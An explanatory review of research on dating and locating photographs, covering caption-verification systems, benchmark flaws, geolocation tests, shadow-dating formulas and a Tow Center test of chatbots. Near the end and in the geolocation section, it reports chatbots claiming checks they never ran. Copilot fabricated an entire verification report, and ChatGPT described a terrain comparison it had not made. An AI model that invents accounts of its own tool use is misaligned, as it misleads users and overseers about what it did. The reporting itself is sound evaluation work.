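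Tonglet and colleagues' program ran one reverse image search per picture, kept the three pages whose text best matched it, and asked a language model about the picture's source, date, location and motivation. The best version gave the exact date in 7.6 percent of cases and the right year in 19.8 percent. They also report a score of 39 percent for how close the dates were, which they translate into an average error of a year and a half. That is doubtful, because the score averages reciprocals of the errors, so a few exact answers and many that are far off could produce the same score.

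The program answered the questions but left a human to judge the caption. COVE, a three-stage system from 2025, judges the caption as well.

COVE begins by retrieving evidence. A reverse image search finds the captions other pages give the picture, and a search for the caption being checked finds the pictures that appear with it. COVE also compares the picture with names and images from Wikipedia to identify people, products and landmarks. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then describes the whole scene and its individual objects.

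Next, the language model Llama 3 predicts the true context under seven headings: source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event. It may answer "Unknown". If the date or location is missing, COVE generates questions from the headings it has filled and looks for answers in Wikipedia. Knowing the event and the people, for example, may be enough to find the year.

Finally, a model compares the caption with the predicted context and labels it accurate or out of context.

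A few shortcut rules settle some cases before the prediction begins. One accepts a caption if another page shows the picture with exactly the same words. The rules caused hardly any of the errors the paper examined, but this one would be dangerous on the open web. People copy false captions along with the pictures, so the rule would accept a false caption that another page had repeated word for word. An agent should accept such a match only if it can trace the matching page to the photographer, the agency or another source with its own knowledge of the event.

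Tonglet and colleagues tested COVE on real misinformation using 624 pictures from 5Pils, each paired with a false caption that fact-checkers had refuted and a true one that GPT-4 wrote from their findings. With Llama 3, COVE classified 58.2 percent of the captions correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It recognised 83.3 percent of the false captions as false but only 33.0 percent of the true ones as true. Accuracy rose to 95.9 percent when the researchers gave it the true context instead of the context it had predicted.

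Part of that rise comes from the test's design, because GPT-4 wrote the true captions from the same context. But the false captions came from real posts, and the model still caught 92.1 percent of them, so the final comparison was easy once the context was right. The errors also suggest this, since wrong context accounted for 57.1 percent of them, missing context for 36.9 percent, and faulty reasoning by Llama 3 for 1.2 percent. Many of the wrong items were irrelevant Wikipedia entries, especially for pictures from Africa and South Asia.

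In this test, COVE also did not use the retrieved pages' publication dates, the evidence that human checkers rely on most. It used only the pages' titles, to keep the comparison with other systems fair. It therefore could not sort copies of a picture by age, which probably helps explain why its dates were so poor.

A picture's predicted context can help people judge its captions. In a small study, six students judged three new captions for each of 30 news pictures. Three of the students then saw the context that COVE had predicted, and their accuracy by majority vote rose from 34.4 to 85.6 percent. The other three saw explanations from SNIFFER, a system that points out inconsistencies between picture and caption, and their accuracy rose from 38.9 to 60.0 percent. The predicted context may have helped more because readers can compare a date and a place with any caption, while an explanation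 of why one caption is wrong may not help with the next.

Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) later collected 4,982 pictures and 6,980 claims in ten languages from 22 fact-checking organisations for *M4FC*. On this larger set, COVE predicted the context no better than most of the general-purpose models they tried, so its elaborate retrieval may matter less as the underlying models improve.

### Results from 2026

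*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition early in the year that tested complete systems on real claims. It used 1,297 claims from fact-checking articles, 352 of them for the final test. A verdict counted only if the system had also retrieved at least about 30 percent of the evidence human annotators had found. The best of six teams scored 54.6 percent, compared with 11.4 percent for the organisers' baseline.

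The evidence requirement matters because a system that called every claim false would have given the right verdict for 78 percent of the test. But the scores are rough, because a language model judged the evidence and its ratings correlated only weakly with those of people (0.31 for coverage, against 0.50 between two people). All the systems did very badly on the few claims whose right answer was "not enough evidence". The SAFE-MR system addresses this weakness by being able to withhold a verdict.

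*AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes the third-placed entry, which scored 34.7 percent with one model query per claim and one reverse image search per picture. Its developers used Google Lens to supplement results the organisers had already collected with another Google service. Cao and colleagues conclude from the competition that systems need several reverse image search engines, because a single one may return nothing.

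In *RW-Post*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) separated finding evidence from using it. They took 1,268 social media posts that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated and asked models to label each claim true, false or unproven. The models received the text of the post, either alone or with the picture, the evidence from the Snopes article, or both. The table gives the share of correct labels.

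| Given to the model | GPT-4o-mini | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30.6% | 24.7% | 30.9% |
| Text and picture | 34.5% | 26.9% | 30.3% |
| Text and evidence | 84.5% | 47.9% | 44.0% |
| Text, picture and evidence | 83.8% | 47.3% | 40.8% |

These are small or old models, and the figures for Qwen2-VL cover only the half of its answers that followed the required format, but the pattern is still informative. Evidence made a large difference to GPT-4o-mini's score, while the picture added four points at most and sometimes lowered it. Xu and colleagues think this shows that models struggle to combine pictures with text. Another possible explanation is that the pictures contained little useful information. A photograph rarely shows that it comes from another year, and the model no longer needs it once the evidence names the real event.

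Someone who already knew the answer had selected that evidence. When GPT-4o-mini had to search for its own evidence as part of AgentFact, accuracy was 57.8 percent. AgentFact runs text searches and a reverse image search, sorts the pictures it finds into near-duplicates, other views of the same event and unrelated ones, and searches again if its confidence is low. The gap of almost 27 points from 84.5 percent suggests, like the COVE results, that finding the right context is harder than judging a caption against it.

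An agent can also reach the correct verdict without finding out what a picture shows. One post in the collection shows a photograph of 26 people with the claim that they were corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. The human fact-checker found the original caption at the picture agency Getty Images, according to which the photograph shows convicted criminals at a sentencing rally in Wenzhou in 2004. AgentFact also answered "false", but the Getty page it cited was a list of search results for stock photographs of death row inmates. The page had no information about this photograph, so a reader could not use it to confirm the verdict.

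*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both the verdicts and the evidence given by newer models. It asks whether the situation in each of 1,527 uncaptioned pictures, some of them generated, is factual. Working from the picture alone, GPT-5.5 reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its scores on factual and non-factual pictures) of 75.9 percent, but its explanations contained sufficient evidence for only 3.7 percent of the pictures. When it could run reverse image searches, read source pages and compare pictures, its balanced accuracy rose slightly to 78.1 percent, and the share of pictures with sufficient evidence rose to 50.5 percent. With the same tools, Gemini 3.7 Flash improved from 75.6 to 81.6 percent in balanced accuracy and from 9.1 to 42.9 percent in sufficient evidence.

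The tools mainly gave the models reasons for verdicts that the models could often guess. Guessing may be easier on this test than with miscaptioned photographs, because some of the test's false pictures show events that never happened, and a real photograph of a flood with the wrong caption doesn't contain that clue.

### Judging a known place and date

If pictures carried a reliable record of where and when they were taken, there would be no need to search for older copies. Peterka and Bohacek tested whether language models could use such a record. They paid four people to estimate where and when the main picture in each of 200 news articles originated, then used ChatGPT-4o to generate other places and dates that did not fit the article. The resulting News Media Provenance Dataset has 637 combinations of an article, a place and a date. The models receive the article and the record, but not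 the picture, and judge separately whether the place and the date are relevant to the story.

Six models judged the place correctly in 64 to 81 percent of cases and the date in 42 to 58 percent. Roughly half the records give the right place and roughly half give the right date, so several models did no better on dates than random guessing. The best model, ChatGPT-4o, judged both correctly for 45 percent of the items.

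Dates may really be harder than places. An article usually names the place where something happened, while an editor may properly illustrate it with a portrait from years before. But the human estimates behind the dataset are also less accurate for dates. On five articles that all four people annotated, they gave the correct place 80 percent of the time and the correct date only 56 percent, almost the same as the best models' scores. Peterka and Bohacek have therefore shown that models agree less with these labels about time than about place, and some of that disagreement could come from errors in the labels.

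### High scores on artificial captions

Researchers need thousands of examples to train a detector, and fact-checkers do not produce that many. The common substitute is a dataset called NewsCLIPpings, whose makers took news photographs and gave some of them captions that belonged to other photographs. Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych tested four systems on these artificial swaps and on the real false captions from 5Pils:

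| System | Artificial swaps | Real false captions |
|---|---|---|
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% |
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% |
| COVE with Llama 3 | 86.7% | 58.2% |

The ranking is almost reversed on real captions, and RED-DOT did worse than guessing. The artificial task is easier because both the picture and its true caption come from a newspaper and are often still online together. COVE's shortcut rules, which look for exact matches without predicting any context, caught more than a third of the swaps. People also write real false captions to suit the picture, for example by presenting a flood in one country as a flood in another. A caption taken from a different news photograph may fit much less well.

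Collections of real cases have a different defect. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so researchers must find true captions elsewhere. Geng and colleagues warn that captions taken from newspapers differ in style from social media posts. The true captions that GPT-4 wrote for 5Pils raise a similar concern. If true and false captions come from different kinds of writer, a model can learn to tell them apart by style without using the picture.

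Khatiwada's dataset, NepOOC-M, contains 545 pictures from Nepal, each with one true and one false caption. A model that read only the captions scored 94.65 on a 100-point measure that averages performance on true and false captions, slightly higher than the 94.56 scored by a model that also saw the pictures.

Khatiwada traced the reason to punctuation. Of the true captions, 97.8 percent end with a full stop or its Devanagari equivalent, compared with 10.8 percent of the false ones. A simple statistical model given only punctuation and similar features of style scored 92.5. When Khatiwada removed all punctuation and retrained the two larger models, their scores fell to 73.9 and 72.6. Replacing the test pictures with black rectangles or with pictures from other pairs changed at most one of 228 predictions.

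Giving each picture both a true and a false caption prevents a model from solving the test from the picture alone, but the model may still be able to ignore the picture and judge by the caption. NewsCLIPpings avoids this by using every caption twice, once with the right photograph and once with a wrong one. The ideal test would do the same with false captions that people have actually used. In the meantime, as Khatiwada recommends, anyone who reports a score on a benchmark that gives each picture two captions should also report the score of a model that sees only the text. *UNMATCH* notes that an earlier dataset, VERITE, had already shown how models can appear to succeed without relating the picture to the words.

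### When the model follows the text instead of the picture

An agent usually receives a picture together with its caption, and the caption can change what the model reports seeing. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested this with 998 cases, half using ordinary photographs and half using scenes that contradict common sense. To each of the odd scenes they added a false text describing what one would normally expect, then asked a question whose answer is visible in the picture.

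They compared three arrangements. In the first, the model saw only the picture and the question. In the second, it also saw the false text, with an instruction to give priority to the picture. In the third, it described the picture without seeing the text, and a second call to the model then weighed the description against the text. The table shows accuracy on the odd scenes.

| Model | Picture only | Picture and false text | Description first, then text |
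|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 followed the false text even though it was instructed to give priority to the picture. The other five models did better with the false text than with the picture alone, possibly because the picture-only prompt lacked that instruction. The study is strong evidence that text can override a picture for one model, and weaker evidence that it generally does. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect depended on the text's relevance and position and on the size of the model.

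Describing the picture first helped five of the six models, but hiding the text explains only part of the gain. GPT-5.1 scored 63.7 percent when it went through the same two steps but saw the text in both. Hiding the text during the description raised its score by another 20.5 points. The same change raised the scores of four other models by between 3.5 and 8.2 points and lowered Kimi-K2.5's by about five.

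The wording of the false text also mattered. Gemini wrote the original texts, and GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the odd scenes. With the new texts, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0 percent when it saw the picture and text together, and the other three models tested did better this way than when they described the picture first. Lai and Huang therefore do not recommend one arrangement for every model. A developer would have to test the arrangements on the model that the agent uses.

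News photographs also differ from these odd scenes, where the picture visibly contradicts the text. A photograph of a flooded street may contain nothing that contradicts a caption naming the wrong city, so a careful description may not expose the error. Writing down the visible details before the model reads the caption still helps, because it gives the agent details to search with that the caption hasn't influenced. A model that has read "Kabul" may report an indistinct flag or shop sign as Afghan, and the agent would then search for the wrong thing.

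Such a description can still be wrong because, even without a caption, a model may report what is typical instead of what the picture shows. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) gives the example of a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder, which a model may report as a parrot. On unusual pictures like this, eleven open models gave the answer the picture supported in 64 to 82 percent of cases. They relied more on what is typical when the picture was blurred, and the three newer commercial models in the study, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, were also sensitive to image quality. If a reverse image search finds a larger or sharper copy, the agent should therefore examine that copy instead of the compressed one in the post.

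## Working out when a photograph or video was taken

When a reverse image search finds no older copy of a picture, an investigator has to date the picture from what it shows, which is called chronolocation. This begins with geolocation, working out where the camera stood, because most clues to a date are local. Snow on a pavement helps only if the investigator knows which town's weather records to check, and a shadow gives the time only if the latitude is known. A video usually offers more clues than a photograph, since the camera may turn to show a whole street and the sound may include speech or a song.

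### Fixing the place

An investigator lists the features that would look the same on any day, such as the layout of a junction, a church tower or the outline of a ridge. They then search maps, satellite images and street-level photographs for a place where all of these features fit. Readable signs and the language they are in narrow the search.

Language models have become good at working out where a photograph was taken. Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public sources, has tested them in three rounds. In June 2025 it ran 500 tests with its own holiday photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* covers the second round, two months later, when Google's AI Mode came first and the new GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high. One picture showed a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes.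 Only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Many of the older models chose Scheveningen, a Dutch resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier, and two versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France.

*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) describes the third round, from October 2026. The testers used 52 photographs that had never been online and asked the models for a single pair of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the pictures within 25 km, and several placed at least ten within 1 km, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

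Bellingcat was checking a claim that Anthropic had made a month earlier in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), that the best models are nearly superhuman at locating outdoor photographs. On 6,000 Flickr photographs, without search or other tools, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km and placed 23.7 percent within 1 km. The human figure, 151 km, came from top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people locate Google Street View scenes. The comparison is loose, because the players saw different pictures and could look around in them.

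*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) reports a smaller trial by fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻, the Chinese news site known in English as The Paper. They took ten photographs from colleagues' phones, removed the coordinates, and gave them once to each of six tools. The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km. Gemini placed a Los Angeles street in Japan, although the fact-checkers had rated that picture the easiest of the ten. Ten pictures and one run per tool are too few to rank the tools.

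In the trial, some models described using map tools they may not have had full access to, and ChatGPT later said it had not actually run a terrain comparison in Google Earth. A log of an agent's tool calls is better evidence of what it did than its own account. The fact-checkers also warn that after a wrong first guess, further searching tends to collect more material about the wrong place.

### Narrowing the date

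Once the investigator knows the spot, each datable feature in the picture sets a date bound or rules out part of the year.

| Clue | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and roadworks | The picture is later than anything newly built in it and earlier than the demolition of anything still standing | A building may look finished months before it opens |
| Signs and posters | The picture is later than a shop's change of name; a concert poster suggests the weeks before the concert | Old posters stay up |
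| Cars and phones | The picture is later than the model's release | People keep old ones for decades |
| Trees and crops | The season | Spring can come weeks earlier or later from one year to the next |
| Weather | Which days had matching snow, rain or cloud | The nearest weather station may be under a different sky |
| Satellite images | Something changed between two dated images | Cloud and long gaps between images |

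Satellite images can help date a photograph in the same way that archived copies help date a change to a web page. If a building gets a new roof, the work was finished between the last image without the roof and the first image with it. A photograph that shows the roof half built probably comes from the same period. The dates used must be those on which the satellite images were captured, since a map website may display images that are several years old.

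Most of these clues narrow the date to a season or a year. Weather is one of the few that can distinguish one day from the next, and it works best when other clues have already narrowed the date to a few weeks.

### What the file's metadata can show

A photograph straight from a camera usually carries a date in its Exif data, but that date comes from the camera's clock. The owner may never have set the clock, or may have flown to another time zone without changing it. Before 2016 the Exif standard had no field for the time zone, so "09:30" in an older file could be 09:30 in any time zone. If the camera also recorded a satellite position, it may have stored the satellites' time in universal time. Comparing the two times shows which time zone the camera was set to, and a difference that matches no time zone, such as 3 hours 22 minutes, shows that its clock was wrong.

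Other dates in a file may be unrelated to when the picture was taken. Editing software may add the time of the last change. Scanning a print from 1974 or taking a screenshot creates a file with that day's date. The date a computer shows beside a downloaded file is often only the download date.

Free software can change any of these fields without leaving an obvious trace, so the investigator should check a metadata date against the picture. If the file gives a date in January and the trees in a Berlin park are in full leaf, the date is wrong. If the date and the picture agree, the date is more believable, but a careful forger would have chosen one that fits. Missing metadata is no reason for suspicion, because most social media platforms remove it.

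### Telling the time from a shadow

The length of a shadow depends on the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon. On level ground, with an upright object,

tan(elevation) = height / shadow length.

Only the ratio of the object's height to its shadow's length matters, so an investigator can use a picture that shows both clearly without knowing the actual height. Suppose a post 2.0 m high casts a shadow 2.4 m long at 52.5° north, the latitude of Berlin. Dividing 2.0 by 2.4 gives 0.833, the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so that angle is about 39.8°.

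A second formula connects the elevation to the date and time:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) sin(declination) + cos(latitude) cos(declination) cos(hour angle).

The declination is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead. It rises from −23.4° at the December solstice to +23.4° at the June solstice, then falls again, and it is almost the same on a given date every year. The hour angle is the time from solar noon, when the sun is highest, converted to degrees at 15° per hour.

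Even without knowing the time of day, the investigator can use the post's shadow to rule out about half of the year. The sun is highest at solar noon, when its elevation in Berlin is 37.5° plus its declination. It can therefore reach 39.8° only when its declination is at least 2.3°, which is from about 26 March to 17 September.

If the date is 21 June, the declination is 23.4° and the second formula gives

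cos(hour angle) = (0.640 − 0.793 × 0.398) / (0.609 × 0.917) = 0.581.

The hour angle is therefore about 54.5°, which is 3 hours 38 minutes before or after solar noon. Solar noon in Berlin on 21 June is at about 13:08 summer time, so the picture was taken at about 9:30 or 16:46.

The direction of the shadow shows which of the two times is right. At 9:30 the sun is a little south of east, so the shadow points a little north of west. At 16:46 it points a little north of east. To tell which way the shadow points, the investigator needs the compass direction of something in the picture, such as a street. Once the exact spot is known, the investigator can read that direction from a map.

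Direction also helps when the date is unknown. If the bearing is the sun's compass direction, measured clockwise from north, then

sin(declination) = sin(latitude) sin(elevation) + cos(latitude) cos(elevation) cos(bearing).

Suppose the same 2.4 m shadow points north-east. The sun is then in the south-west, at a bearing of 225°, and the formula gives a declination of 10.2°. The sun has that declination around 16 April and 26 August, and on either date the shadow would fall this way about 2 hours 14 minutes after solar noon. Bare branches or ripe crops could help distinguish April from August. The year can't be worked out from shadows, because the sun follows the same path every year.

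Measurement errors affect the date more than the time. If the shadow's true length is 5 percent more or less than 2.4 m, the time on 21 June changes by only about ten minutes. With the north-east shadow, the same error widens the date from 26 August to a range of about 23 to 30 August. If the direction could also be wrong by 5°, the range grows to about 18 August to 3 September. The investigator could then check the weather on those seventeen days.

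The method is least reliable near the solstices, when the sun's declination hardly changes from day to day. Someone who measured the post's noon shadow on 21 June as 5 percent too long would calculate a date of about 2 June or 10 July. Sloping ground, a leaning post or a blurred shadow tip can easily cause an error of that size.

A rough location is enough for some dating methods. An error of 37 km, the median for Mythos Preview, changes the latitude by at most a third of a degree. For a noon shadow near an equinox, that shifts the estimated date by less than a day. But an agent that knows the place only to within 37 km can't tell which way the street runs, so it can't use the shadow's direction, and it can't look up a particular building's construction date.

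### Shadows in a published investigation

Investigators seldom do these calculations by hand. The Global Investigative Journalism Network has republished a tutorial by Bellingcat's Youri van der Weide on using SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's direction and the length of shadows for any place, date and time. Van der Weide notes that Bellingcat's Nick Waters used chronolocation to investigate the execution of two Armenian men by Azerbaijani forces in Nagorno-Karabakh.

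Van der Weide's example works in the opposite direction, from a known time to an unknown place. An Instagram user posted a video from an apartment window on 22 November 2020, with a timestamp of 16:31. The upload time matched the time in Portugal and the user spoke Portuguese, so van der Weide guessed that the place was near Lisbon, the country's largest urban area.

According to SunCalc, the sun was in the south-west at that moment, shortly before sunset. In the video it was over the sea, to the right of the person filming. The camera was therefore facing south, so the sea lay to the south and the avenue below ran roughly east to west. This ruled out the towns south of the river Tagus and most of the estuary north-east of Lisbon. No opposite shore was visible, so the place had to be further west, towards the open ocean.

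Van der Weide then followed the coast on a map, looking for a four-lane avenue with a row of palm trees and an elongated roundabout, and found the Avenida da República in Oeiras. The whole search took five to ten minutes.

The roundabout looked new, and the tutorial warns that a map's default satellite images may not include it. If a dated satellite image showed the avenue before the roundabout was built, a video of the roundabout with no timestamp would have to be later than the image.

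The sun's position alone would have left an investigator who knew the street but not the time with two possible dates in every year. By the formulas above, the sun in this video stood about 7° above the horizon at a bearing of about 237°. It returns to the same position around 20 January, about 25 minutes later by the clock.

### How well models judge the year

Models can often date an object more easily than the photograph that contains it. In *A Matter of Time*, Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025) built TIME10k, a collection of 10,091 pictures of cars, phones, ships, musical instruments, aircraft and weapons. They tested 37 models that score how well a picture matches a sentence. Each model compared each picture with sentences such as "Was built in the year 1987", one for every year from 1700 to 2024, and the best match was its answer.

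The best model was wrong by 6.2 years on average. Its error was under three years for cars and phones, about 18 for ships and about 33 for musical instruments. Cars and phones make up 87 percent of the collection, so the overall average mostly reflects them. The wording of the text also mattered. For one family of models, the average error was about 48 years when the text contained only the year and about seven years when it included the phrase "Was built in the year".

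The correct answer for each image in TIME10k is the year the object in it first appeared. A photograph of a 1965 car may be from 2025, so the answer gives only the earliest possible date for the picture. If an agent relied on a model's estimate that a 2018 phone was from 2021, it would wrongly reject a caption from 2019. It would do better to use the model to identify the phone and then look up the release date.

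In *GTPred*, Li, Chen and Wang (2026) asked models what year a photograph was taken. The test used 370 photographs spanning more than 120 years, and the models had no internet access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.88 out of 1 for the year and 0.85 for the place. The year score shows that a strong model can often get close to the right year. The two scores give partial credit in different ways, so their similarity doesn't prove that the tasks are equally hard.

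Li and colleagues also gave six models the correct place and asked for the year. Four did worse than without it. Fixing the place first is still good advice for investigators, because they can then look up local records, which these models could not do.

In *Seeing Time*, Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take a lack of colour as a sign of age. They showed each model 1,200 pairs of colour photographs and asked which photograph in each pair was older. They repeated the test with only the older photograph in greyscale, then with only the newer one. The table gives the share of correct answers.

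| Model | Both in colour | Older picture grey | Newer picture grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 86.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.8% | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 90.6% | 24.9% |

Removing colour can also remove real evidence, such as the faded tones of old film. That would explain the lower scores in the last column, but not the higher scores when the older picture was grey, so the models must have been using greyness itself as a clue. InternVL scored below chance when the newer picture was grey. Pictures of electronics fooled the models less than pictures of politics or sport, probably because a phone's design is a strong clue to its age.

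Most old photographs are black and white, so a lack of colour is some evidence of age. But anyone can easily convert a new photograph to black and white, and a person who wants to pass it off as historical has a reason to do so. A developer can test whether an agent relies on colour by giving it the same picture in colour and in black and white, and checking whether the estimated year changes much.

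Zhou and colleagues asked models for the exact year of 1,028 photographs taken between 1952 and 2025, after removing any with a visible year. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 55.6 percent, with an average error of 1.9 years, and GPT-5.2 for 41.0 percent, with an average error of 3.6 years. Many of the pictures show famous events such as the Olympic Games, so a model may be able to date them by recognising the event. Ordinary street scenes would probably be harder to date.

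### Season, month and hour

*TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested more precise dating with 1,455 pictures from 80 countries, chosen to avoid landmarks and readable text. The models had to give the season, month and local time as well as the place. The researchers took the correct answers from the files' metadata, and annotators checked them against the shadows, plants and weather in the pictures. The table compares the best model on each task with graduates in geology or geography and with undergraduates.

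| Task | Best model | Experts | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 77.6% | 67.9% | 46.0% |
| Season | 65.8% | 86.6% | 68.9% |
| Month | 48.2% | 46.1% | 28.4% |
| Time to within an hour | 33.7% | 57.9% | 41.9% |

Wasi and colleagues write that the models fall well short of experts on every question about time. Their results support this for the season and the hour, but o4-mini did slightly better than the experts on the month. The top scores in the table also overstate how well any single model did, because they come from three different models. The one that was best at the hour was not the best at the month or the country.

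The errors suggest that the models recognise types of scene rather than work out where the sun is. Sunrise and sunset look alike, and one answer was off by about 11 hours because the model confused them. Estimates for night scenes clustered around popular evening times such as 20:30. In narrow streets, where buildings block the light, the models tended to guess too late. In 16 percent of cases, the hour GPT-5-mini gave did not fit its own description of the daylight.

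Shadows did not help much. GPT-5-mini got within an hour for fewer than a quarter of the pictures in which the sun or shadows were the main clue to the time. The models were estimating by eye, and most of them are now old. An agent that can run code could measure the shadow and apply the formulas, but TimeSpot did not test that.

### Why the exact day is so hard

Tonglet and colleagues tested how well NewsRECON, which uses news articles when reverse image search is unavailable, could date photographs to the day. They began with 415,193 articles and used a language model to remove those about things a photograph could not show. This left 88,859 articles from 2010 to 2023, about 87 percent from the New York Times and the rest from the Guardian.

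For each article, the language model wrote up to five captions for pictures that might accompany it. NewsRECON compares a new picture with these captions and retrieves the closest articles. To find the place, it reorders these articles by how well their locations match the picture. To find the date, it groups articles that share a location and were published at about the same time, then ranks the groups by how well they match the picture.

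NewsRECON's top answer gave the exact date for 3.2 percent of New York Times photographs and the correct location for 30.0 percent, with the articles containing the photographs removed from the collection. Its top five answers included the correct date for 9.6 percent and the correct location for 42.5 percent. Giving the top three articles to the model Qwen2.5-VL raised that model's scores from 3.2 to 4.8 percent for the date and from 32.5 to 35.5 percent for the location.

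Tonglet and colleagues also examined 50 pictures by hand and counted 15 wrong places and 36 wrong dates. The retrieved articles included the right date for only three of the 50. After using the articles, Qwen2.5-VL corrected its answer for the place in five cases but abandoned a correct answer in six. An agent should therefore not accept a similar-looking news story as proof.

Part of the gap between 3.2 and 30.0 percent comes from the scoring. A date that is one day off counts as wrong, while a correct location can be a whole city. NewsRECON also uses the articles' publication dates, so a Wednesday report about a Tuesday fire gives the wrong day even if it covers the right fire. Many of the wrong dates were therefore closer than the 3.2 percent suggests. In many of the hand-checked cases, the articles improved the model's date without making it exact.

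A street keeps its buildings, road markings and hills for years, so a reference photograph from any of those years can help an investigator identify it. But to identify the day, the investigator needs a record of that particular day. Most streets look the same on Tuesday as on Wednesday, and the picture often contains nothing that distinguishes the two.

The shortage of day-by-day records also affects training. Tonglet and colleagues had too few articles from the same day as each training picture, so they also accepted articles from some days before or after it. Training on such pairs teaches a system to find the right period more than the exact day. A larger collection of articles would help only a little. When the researchers cut theirs to a third of its size, the combined score for date and place fell by 1.2 points.

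An agent has a realistic chance of dating a picture to the day if the picture shows something that happened once and left a dated record, such as a fire, a football match or a snowstorm. The agent can then search for that specific event. If the picture shows just an ordinary street, even careful work may only narrow the date to within several weeks.

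## How chatbots perform on news pictures

News photographs should be among the easiest pictures to date, because they show events that happened once and picture agencies publish them with the place, date and photographer's name. In the summer of 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether chatbots could find those details. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes the test.

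### The Tow Center's ten photographs

The testers showed seven chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists from prominent agencies and asked whether each picture was real, who took it, and where and when. The chatbots were Perplexity, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Grok (the chatbot on the social network X) and two versions of ChatGPT, o4-mini-high and the newly released GPT-5 Thinking. All ten pictures were genuine and widely published, so a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

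Only 14 of the 280 queries, or 5 percent, produced the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, getting all three right just over a quarter of the time. If the testers divided the queries evenly among the seven chatbots, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 fully correct answers, and the other six together gave about three in 240 attempts.

An answer with the right place and date but the wrong photographer counted as a failure. The chatbots found the location more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer, so they recognised the event more than 5 percent of the time. The photographer's name still matters, because it can lead an investigator to the original caption.

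The chatbots failed mainly because of how they searched. A reverse image search engine turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint in its index. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words, searched the web for that description, and refined the search as results came in.

One of the ten pictures shows people walking through a flooded street in Valencia. Alberto Saiz took it for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024, and Google's reverse image search finds news articles that print it, many with a clear credit. Perplexity Pro Search took a longer route:

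1. It noted a white number plate with black characters and a blue European Union band, walls of stucco with stone or brick trim, and muddy brown water.
2. It turned these details into search terms and identified the Valencia floods and the date.
3. It searched for photographers who had covered the floods and settled on Saiz.

All three answers were right, but this was the only one of the ten pictures that Perplexity Pro identified fully. The last step is also a weak method, because several photographers may cover the same flood, and a list of their names doesn't show who took a given picture.

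Grok's Deep Research mode picked up many of the same clues in the Valencia photograph, along with a shirt that read "Venice Beach". It narrowed the search to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy, and chose Italy because the other clues were European. Once a chatbot had the wrong place, it often got the date and photographer wrong too.

A description also loses the details that distinguish one picture from another. With Deep Research switched on, o4-mini-high identified a photograph of a Moroccan kitchen after the September 2023 earthquake as a kitchen in Kharkiv after Russian shelling. A phrase like "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" could describe either kitchen.

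According to CJR, GPT-5 did better partly because it sometimes appeared to run a reverse image search and then gave the URLs of pages that contained the picture. The low scores therefore reflect both poor judgment and the lack of a tool that developers can add. The EviScene results for GPT-5.5, described earlier, suggest that reverse image search helps a model find evidence much more than it changes the verdict.

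Searching by description is still useful for a picture that has never been online. Most of the chatbots could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a protest in Los Angeles, which helped them find the exact spot. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told the testers that a chatbot's reasoning is often a first draft and is valuable when it offers "a place or a clue you can go verify".

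### False alarms and invented checks

Every chatbot in the test labeled at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high mislabeled six of the ten. GPT-5 made this mistake with a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza. It wrote that a thorough reverse search had not found the picture at any reputable outlet or agency, and that the press would have published such a striking scene if it were real.

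The photograph had in fact appeared in the press. Even if a search had found nothing, that would have been weak evidence, because Google's reverse image search failed on about a third of the pictures that fact-checkers had already traced to earlier copies. Some verdicts also changed when the testers replaced a downloaded photograph with a screenshot of it.

Copilot gave the worst answer, about a screenshot of a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar. It reported that it had extracted the Exif data, run the picture through three reverse image search engines, analysed the shadows with a Bellingcat tool and searched US Copyright Office records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the photograph at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. The screenshot contained no Exif data, and the testers found that Copilot had made up the whole report.

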